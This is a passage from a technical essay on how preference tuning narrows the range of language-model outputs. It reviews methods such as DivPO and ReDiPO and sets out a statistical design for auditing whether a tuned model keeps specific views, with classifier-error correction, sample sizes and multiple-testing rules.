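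Experiments on creative writing are closer to ordinary preference tuning. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, examines the emotional arc of stories (how the mood develops, such as from misfortune to recovery) and the type of opening. Both became less varied even when the model was trained with techniques meant to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that training exploits and amplifies preferences that are only implicit in the reward. If the reward slightly favors hopeful endings, for instance, training could make them more common until most stories have one. Varied vocabulary wouldn't prevent this, because two stories can follow the same arc without sharing any distinctive words.

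### Gains from choosing different preference pairs

Several teams report that preference tuning can increase diversity. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents DivPO, a method that changes only how developers choose the preference pairs. They sample several answers to a prompt and score them with a reward model. They then use the most unusual high-scoring answer as the preferred one and the most typical low-scoring answer as the rejected one. They can judge how unusual an answer is by its probability under the model, by how rare its words are, or by asking an LLM judge.

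In one test, models had to invent 10,000 people, each with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. The score for each attribute was the number of different values divided by the number of correctly formatted outputs. The average score was 8.5% for online DPO, which samples new answers during training, and 54.1% for the best online version of DivPO. This is a large improvement on three specified attributes. The paper's headline gain of 45.6% is the difference in percentage points.

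In the same table, offline DPO's lower score for first names probably doesn't show a loss of diversity. It scored 23%, against 30% for the model it started from, but only 46% of the starting model's outputs had the right format, and a ratio of this kind falls as the sample grows, as distinct-n does. Multiplying each score by the number of valid outputs gives about 1,390 different names in 4,551 outputs before DPO and about 2,280 in 9,925 afterwards. A fair comparison would require samples of the same size.

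For stories, Lanchantin and colleagues report that DivPO increased diversity by 74.6% over DPO. That score counts the different words models produced when asked to list five words that could be used in a story with a given title. The original Llama model then wrote a paragraph from each list. With the DivPO setting that produced the 74.6% gain, the paragraphs based on DivPO's lists contained 15% more different words than those based on DPO's. Neither figure measures how much the plots varied, and the second describes paragraphs that the DivPO model didn't write.

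Jain and colleagues also used their task-specific LLM judges to count different answers before and after further preference tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The count didn't collapse, and sometimes rose. But the starting model had already been post-trained, so it may have lost much of its range before this experiment. They also tried DARLING, a reinforcement learning method that rewards both quality and difference, with GPT-4o judging difference by task-specific rules. This generally produced a larger number of different answers than a version without those rules. This result is more hopeful for judge rewards than the one in mathematics, but people or a judge not used in training would need to confirm the gain.

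Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) describe a better-controlled preference-tuning experiment in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*. They reason that tuning may have removed some answers from the model's own samples, so their method, ReDiPO, draws 16 answers from the base model as well as 16 from the tuned one. The tuned model then rewrites the base model's answers in its own style. After removing unsafe and low-scoring answers, they pair answers that have similar rewards and prefer the one whose nearest neighbour is further away in embedding space. They then train the tuned model on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

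They scored the results by the number of groups that NoveltyBench's classifier found among ten answers.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Tuned + DivPO | Tuned + ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

ReDiPO selected pairs by embedding distance, but a separate classifier scored the results, so the method couldn't score well merely by increasing embedding distance. On OLMo, choosing the pairs at random removed nearly all of the gain. The researchers tried nine settings on the same benchmark and reported the best, but even the worst scored 6.30, above the tuned model's 5.57. Length doesn't seem to explain the gains. The classifier is the weak point in this evidence because it agreed poorly with people in Jain and colleagues' check.

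DivPO didn't improve any of the three models on this benchmark, which suggests that a gain in unusual words or names may not carry over to answers that users would count as different. The result doesn't refute the original gains, because Samuel and colleagues used their own implementation and different training prompts.

Readers can check the printed answers by hand. When asked to name a style of combat sport, the tuned Llama model named three different styles in ten tries, mostly boxing, while ReDiPO named five. When asked for a monster and its backstory, the tuned Qwen model kept inventing the ghost of a lost child. ReDiPO's monsters include a stone and a spider, although many names still begin with "Glimmer" or "Gloom" and some backstories still involve lost children.

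ReDiPO is less likely to restore other kinds of range. The tuned model rewrites every answer from the base model, so little of the base model's variety of style can reach the training data. The researchers say their results don't cover variation in style, syntax or long creative writing. For viewpoints, the quality filter may be an obstacle. It used a reward model's scores to discard between 48% and 59% of the answers that had passed the safety check. If the reward model gives answers with an unpopular but defensible view scores that are too low, the filter removes them before anyone measures diversity, and ReDiPO can't restore that view.

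## How to build an audit that could support the claim

Developers of compressed language models, which save memory by storing weights with fewer bits, often claim that compression left performance unchanged. The claim that preference tuning left range unchanged has the same form. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined the evidence for 16 such claims about compression. None came with a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference would still count as unchanged, or with item-by-item results for the tasks it rested on. Readers can't check the claims, though Singh doesn't call any of them false.

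The averages also hid changes that cancelled out. Two compressed versions of one model scored only 0.58 percentage points apart on 1,000 maths problems, yet 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong between the two versions and 8.5% went from wrong to right. A diversity score can likewise stay the same when a model loses one view and gains another. An audit of range therefore needs a separate count for each kind of answer and a tolerance fixed before anyone sees the results.

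### Name the axes and list the options

The developer starts by writing down which axes matter for the product, such as stance for a chatbot that discusses politics or solution method for a maths tutor, and how much loss on each would be acceptable. They do this before seeing any results, because anyone who has seen them can choose a tolerance that the results meet. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on models that use software tools (unrelated to the conversation collection of the same name), labels one analysis exploratory because its margin of seven percentage points came from a reviewer after the main results were known.

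Each axis also needs a rule for sorting answers. An answer that sets out both sides of compulsory voting contains two views and may support neither. Auditors should record which views an answer presents fairly and, separately, which one, if any, it supports. Otherwise a change from one-sided answers to balanced ones will either look like a loss of range or hide one.

The list of options should draw on people, base-model samples and experts, because each source has gaps. People supply views that no model produces, but the human list of solution methods lacked some that models produced. Base-model samples show what the model could write before tuning, though they often miss rare views. Experts can add uncommon but serious options and remove wrong ones.

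After listing the views, the auditor needs fresh base-model samples to measure their shares. Suppose twenty views each have a true share of 2%, and the auditor draws 50 answers and lists only the views that appear at least twice. Every listed view then has a measured share of at least 4% in those answers, so a tuned model that kept them all at 2% would seem to have cut them by at least half.

For most open-ended tasks, nobody can list every acceptable answer. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the number of valid texts grows exponentially with length, so it includes some tasks whose valid answers are known exactly. For these tasks, it measures diversity as the effective number of valid answers a model gives divided by the number that exist. A model that names only four of twenty valid countries, each equally often, scores 0.2. The formula treats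 all valid answers as equally desirable, which is reasonable for countries but not for political views. An auditor can use such tasks to check that the sampling and labelling methods work before applying those methods to views.

### Collect comparable answers

Both models should get the same prompts, with the same instruction and no hint of the user's opinion. The SFT checkpoint can serve as a second baseline.

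The auditor should draw one set of answers at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens, and a second at the product's settings. A higher temperature can't make up for a narrow model. Banayeeanzade and colleagues ranked next tokens by probability and found valid ones scattered among invalid ones far down the list. Raising the temperature therefore moves much of the probability to invalid ones, and cutting off the bottom of the list removes valid ones too.

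The scoring rules need to stay fixed as well. In a small test on one model, Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from each response, and measured accuracy on school maths problems rose from 23% to 57%.

The audit next needs a quality filter, so that gibberish from the base model doesn't count toward its range. The reward model from training is a poor choice because it may have learned to give low scores to the views the audit is meant to detect. People or a separate classifier should judge whether each answer is acceptable, using a rule that doesn't mention the answer's stance. A view's share is the number of acceptable answers that express it, divided by the number of all the answers drawn.

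The auditor needs separate samples to measure steerable range, as the steering tests on one-sided training showed. The auditor asks the model for each listed view by name and checks that the answer is acceptable and argues for that view. This result should have its own tolerance, because a developer might accept that a view's default share falls by half but still require the model to argue for it in 95% of the requests that ask for it.

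### From a count to a claim

Suppose 10% of a base model's answers on compulsory voting argue that everyone should have to turn up but be free to choose "none of the above". The developer has promised that at least 5% of the tuned model's answers will include this view. In a sample of 200 answers from the tuned model, 14 (7%) do.

The observed share is above the floor, but the true share might not be. The Wilson lower bound gives the smallest true share that is reasonably compatible with the count:

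$$L=\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}-z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of answers, and $z=1.645$ for a one-sided 95% bound. For 14 of 200 it is 4.6%, so the promise isn't established. For 42 of 600, which is also 7%, it is 5.5%, and the model passes. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, because it asks whether the new version is worse by more than a stated amount.

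The more familiar test, for a statistically significant difference, would have misled the developer. If the view appeared in 20 of 200 base-model answers and 14 of 200 tuned ones, the difference isn't significant ($p=0.28$). But small samples often miss real differences, and as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) explains, failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none.

With a large sample, a fall in a view's share can be statistically significant yet small enough to accept. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, allowed a gap of up to ten percentage points between the languages. Four of its twelve models had a detectable gap, but none exceeded 4.8 points, and all twelve passed the test for equivalence.

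The usual textbook interval, based on the normal distribution, is unreliable for small counts. In simulations with 100 data points, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) found that intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a view appears in none of 30 answers, the textbook interval has zero width, as if the view were certainly gone. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

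Auditors should also collect enough answers that a model that meets the standard is unlikely to fail by chance. If the view's true share is 7%, the model has only about a 71% chance of passing with 600 answers, and it needs about 820 for an 80% chance. If the view kept its full 10% share, about 150 answers would give the same 80% chance.

The example treats 5% as a fixed floor. If the promise is instead to keep half of the base model's share, uncertainty about that share also matters. With 60 of 600 base answers and 42 of 600 tuned ones, the result is borderline.

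An audit is more useful if it publishes the bound along with the verdict. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports the tightest margin its data support, so the result doesn't depend on a threshold the researchers picked. In the voting example, a developer could report that the view kept a share of at least 5.5%, and a reader who wants a floor of 8% could see that the evidence doesn't establish one.

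### When the classifier makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the labels are perfect. Suppose instead that a classifier assigns them and wrongly finds the "none of the above" view in 5% of the answers that lack it. Even if tuning removed the view completely, the measured share would still be 5%, which equals the promised floor.

Let $s$ be the fraction of answers with the view that the classifier catches (its sensitivity), and $f$ the fraction of other answers that it mislabels. If the true share is $\theta$, the reported share is

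$$p=s\theta+f(1-\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{p-f}{s-f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, a 1978 method for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. With $s=0.90$ and $f=0.05$, a reported 5% becomes zero, and the reported 7% that seemed to pass becomes $0.02/0.85=2.4\%$, well below the floor. A view with a true share of 5% would be reported as 9.25%, so the reported share has to exceed 9.25% to pass.

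These errors make the audit more likely to conclude wrongly that the model kept its rare views. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low shares and understates high ones. With the error rates above, the judge overstates any view's share below one third and understates any share above it.

The error rates are themselves estimates, from answers that people have also labelled. With $n$ answers from the model, $m_0$ human-labelled answers without the view and $m_1$ with it, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share as

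$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+\theta^2\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right].$$

Suppose the classifier flags 66 of 600 answers, or 11%, and the share corrected for classifier error is 7.1%. If people have labelled 400 answers without the view and 100 with it, the one-sided lower bound is about 3.9%. The model fails, although 42 of 600, or 7%, was enough to pass with perfect labels. Drawing 2,000 answers and labelling 1,500 without the view would raise the bound to about 5.3%, if the rates stayed the same. For a rare view, human labels on answers that lack it narrow the estimate most, because false positives are the main source of error.

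Too few of these labels can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to one film catalogue where the false-positive rate was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected shares were negative.

For a fixed floor, people could instead read every answer that the classifier flags and discard the mistakes. Any answers the classifier misses then count against the model, so the test is conservative. If the true share is 7%, the classifier would flag about 110 of 1,000 answers, and people would confirm about 63. The lower bound for 63 of 1,000 is just above 5%. This method takes far fewer human labels, but it doesn't suit a floor defined relative to the base model, because any of the base model's answers that the classifier missed would lower the floor.

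The auditor must measure the classifier's error rates on each checkpoint separately, because they can differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scored judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from a Qwen model but only 0.09 on answers from a Gemma model. When Fiedler used error rates from one model to correct a comparison of the two, the result in one case was in the wrong direction with high confidence.

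The classifier's error rate could easily differ between the base and tuned models. Tuned answers are often longer and mention opposing views in passing, which a classifier can mistake for support. If it wrongly labels 10% of the tuned model's answers as supporting a view the model no longer supports, but the auditor assumes the base model's 5% error rate, the view gets a corrected share of $0.05/0.85=5.9\%$ and appears to pass.

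A classifier's error rate can also vary among answers from a single model. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a validation set chosen for convenience will be wrong if the classifier makes more errors on certain kinds of content. The human-labelled answers should therefore be a random sample of answers to the audit's own prompts, with extra answers that express rare views. The people labelling them shouldn't see the classifier's verdict. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this makes people more likely to agree with it.

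### Spread the samples over many prompts

Six hundred answers to one question give a precise estimate of a model's range on that question but little information about its range on others. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A claim that a model "kept its range" is nearly always about the wider population, so its uncertainty estimate has to account for the choice of prompts.

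Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, which makes each extra one less informative. If each prompt has $m$ answers and the correlation between two answers to the same prompt is $\rho$, then $n$ answers are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take the 600 answers from the voting example and suppose they came from 60 prompts with ten answers each. A correlation of 0.1 makes them worth 316. At an observed share of 7%, a pass takes about 322, so the model would narrowly fail. With 600 prompts and one answer to each, it would pass. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard adjustment for grouped questions still gives intervals that are too narrow in small samples, and that a Bayesian model of the groups does better.

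With only one answer per prompt, an auditor can't tell whether a view with an average share of 10% appears in a tenth of the answers to every prompt or in all the answers to a tenth of the prompts. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, describes a similar contrast between two reasoning tasks on which models averaged about 83%. On one task, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, and on the other, their results varied less from question to question. An audit can cover both cases by using many prompts with one or two answers each to estimate the overall share, and a smaller set with many answers each to check whether the view disappears from particular questions.

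### Account for the number of axes

Testing many views changes the error rates in a way that depends on the claim. Suppose tuning pushed all twenty tested views just below their floors, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$, and a developer could report that pass without mentioning the failures.

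The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests. *PRISM* does this for its five claims of equivalence, testing each at 1%. An audit of twenty views would test each at 0.25%, and would need about 940 answers, rather than about 320, to certify that a view seen in 7% of them is above a 5% floor.

No correction for multiple tests is needed if the developer claims that every view on the list survived and requires all twenty to pass. If even one view is below its floor, the false claim is accepted only if that view passes by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time. But a model that kept every view may also fail. If each view has an 80% chance of passing and the tests are independent, all twenty pass only about 1% of the time. The solution is to use larger samples, not to drop the views that failed from the list.

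### Keep the instruments out of training

The classifier that labels the audit's responses must not have supplied rewards or chosen training pairs. When the judge that counted mathematical approaches was used as a reward, its count held up much better than an independent judge's. Any embedding model the audit uses must also have been kept out of training. So must the audit's prompts, because a developer who tunes on them could restore the missing views only for those prompts.

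An outside body can keep the prompts secret. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that tests models on datasets their developers can't see. Researchers may contribute datasets, and NIST returns comparative results for leading models. The announcement doesn't mention range, but a set of contested questions with a human-made list of views would fit the format.

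### An image benchmark that scores four axes

Researchers on image generation already use a benchmark, DivGenBench, that scores four axes of diversity separately: facial identity, artistic style, layout, and tone (such as bright, dark or black and white). It has 800 prompts for each axis, and each prompt requests a particular attribute. The benchmark comes from *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which uses "preference mode collapse" for what happens when tuning drives an image model towards the narrow look that its reward model scores highly.

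The D²-Align paper tuned FLUX, an open image model, with three existing methods and with its own, which corrects the reward for the reward model's biases.

| Model | Tone | Layout | Style | Identity (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before tuning | 0.408 | 0.563 | 0.179 | 0.280 |
| D²-Align | 0.412 | 0.636 | 0.253 | 0.251 |
| SRPO | 0.352 | 0.580 | 0.234 | 0.259 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.259 | 0.488 | 0.130 | 0.348 |
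| Flow-GRPO | 0.168 | 0.389 | 0.044 | 0.391 |

Flow-GRPO had the highest score from the reward model but lost three quarters of its style coverage. SRPO improved on identity, style and layout, but its tonal variety fell by 14%. An average over the four axes could have hidden that fall, whereas separate scores show a developer which axis got worse.

DivGenBench covers only part of what an audit needs. Because its prompts name the attribute they want, it tests the range of images a model can produce when asked, rather than the range people get by default. Each axis is reduced to a single score, which can't show which style was lost, and the published table gives no margins of error. The same researchers designed both the benchmark and the method that scores best on it. A text version could keep the separate axes and add a count of the outputs that fall under each option.

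### What cheap metrics are still good for

Standard diversity metrics take very little compute, so a developer can run them at every checkpoint and save human labelling for the checkpoints where the scores change. They work best for detecting large, crude failures. Word-overlap scores catch a model that repeats itself nearly word for word, and most metrics can tell one mathematical approach from several. If embedding distance drops sharply between two checkpoints that follow the same instructions, someone should read the answers, but the audit is still needed when the score holds steady.

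Parikh's census of one-word answers is a good early warning because it needs only 768 short requests per model and no judge. Parikh suggests that running a fixed public test on every release would show whether models are becoming more or less alike. For example, the score fell from 2.11 bits for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. That drop would justify a closer look, although the two models also belong to different product tiers.

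The one-word limit doesn't cause the agreement between models, since "oak" led 95% of the answers to "Name a tree" without the limit and 94% with it. But the models' rankings on the two versions correlated at only 0.58, so the test is better for flagging a problem than for ranking models precisely.

### Options that nobody listed

A list of views will always be incomplete, and tuning could remove a view that nobody thought to list. Auditors can reduce this risk by keeping an "other" category, reading the answers that fall into it, and setting a minimum share for it too. If "other" drops from 8% of acceptable answers to 1%, the model has lost some of its range even if no listed view shrank. This check won't detect one unlisted view replacing another. The developer should therefore publish the list and claim only that the model kept the views on it, not that it kept its range.

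Judges can miss the same views that the list leaves out. A classifier may miss a view when someone expresses it in dialect or without the usual vocabulary, and human labellers may misread arguments they dislike. Measuring error rates for each view, and including people who hold the view among the labellers, would reveal many of these errors. A second judge from another company also helps, but two judges trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

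### Cost

The sample an audit needs depends mostly on how small a loss it has to rule out. Singh calculates that it takes about 2,200 questions to certify that two models score within two percentage points of each other on a common knowledge test, and about 8,700 to certify that they score within one point, because halving the margin quadruples the sample. Testing floors for rare views likewise requires large samples.

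One set of 1,000 default answers can supply the counts for all the listed views, and people then read only the flagged answers. Steering tests are harder to share across views because each view needs its own requests. A developer with a small budget can audit three views properly and claim nothing about the rest, which is more informative than one diversity score for everything.

### Closed models

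Outsiders can run much of this procedure on a closed model. They can show that it presents a view in fewer than 5% of its answers, or that it won't express the view on request, but without a base model or SFT checkpoint to compare, they can't show that preference tuning was responsible. Comparison with a human baseline can show that a view is scarce, and comparison with an older release can show that it used to be more common, but neither separates the effect of preference tuning from other possible causes.

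Outside auditors also have less control over the conditions. Some providers ignore the requested temperature, and a provider can change a model or its hidden instructions during an audit. Auditors also can't study the training stages of closed models, which is why Parikh could study those stages only on open models.

A developer who wants credit for keeping a model's range could give auditors access to the checkpoints. Alternatively, the auditors could send their prompts at the last moment, and the developer could publish every answer from both models. Others could then relabel the answers and try different floors, but they would have to trust that the answers came from the stated checkpoints and that none were left out.

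### Which views deserve a place

People will disagree about what belongs on the list, and statistics can't settle the disagreement. Some would call a view on immigration or abortion a reasonable position that the model must keep, while others would call the same view harmful. Dierking and colleagues separate the normative problem of which principles a system should follow, and who selects them, from the technical problem of making the system follow them. Their training method requires the developer to set a target share for every view, and they leave open how to choose those targets.

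They also point out that an audit must choose between setting a target for each prompt and setting one for all the prompts on a subject together. A target for each prompt would make the model vary its stance when someone repeats a question. They consider it more natural to ask that views appear in the right proportions across all the prompts. That standard lets the model take one fixed side on each question, so a person who cares about a single question may prefer the stricter target for each prompt.

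An auditor can make these disagreements visible by publishing which views were considered, which were rejected and why, and a separate result for every view that someone seriously proposed. A critic who thinks the developer set a view's floor too low, or unfairly left it off the list, can then look up that view's share.
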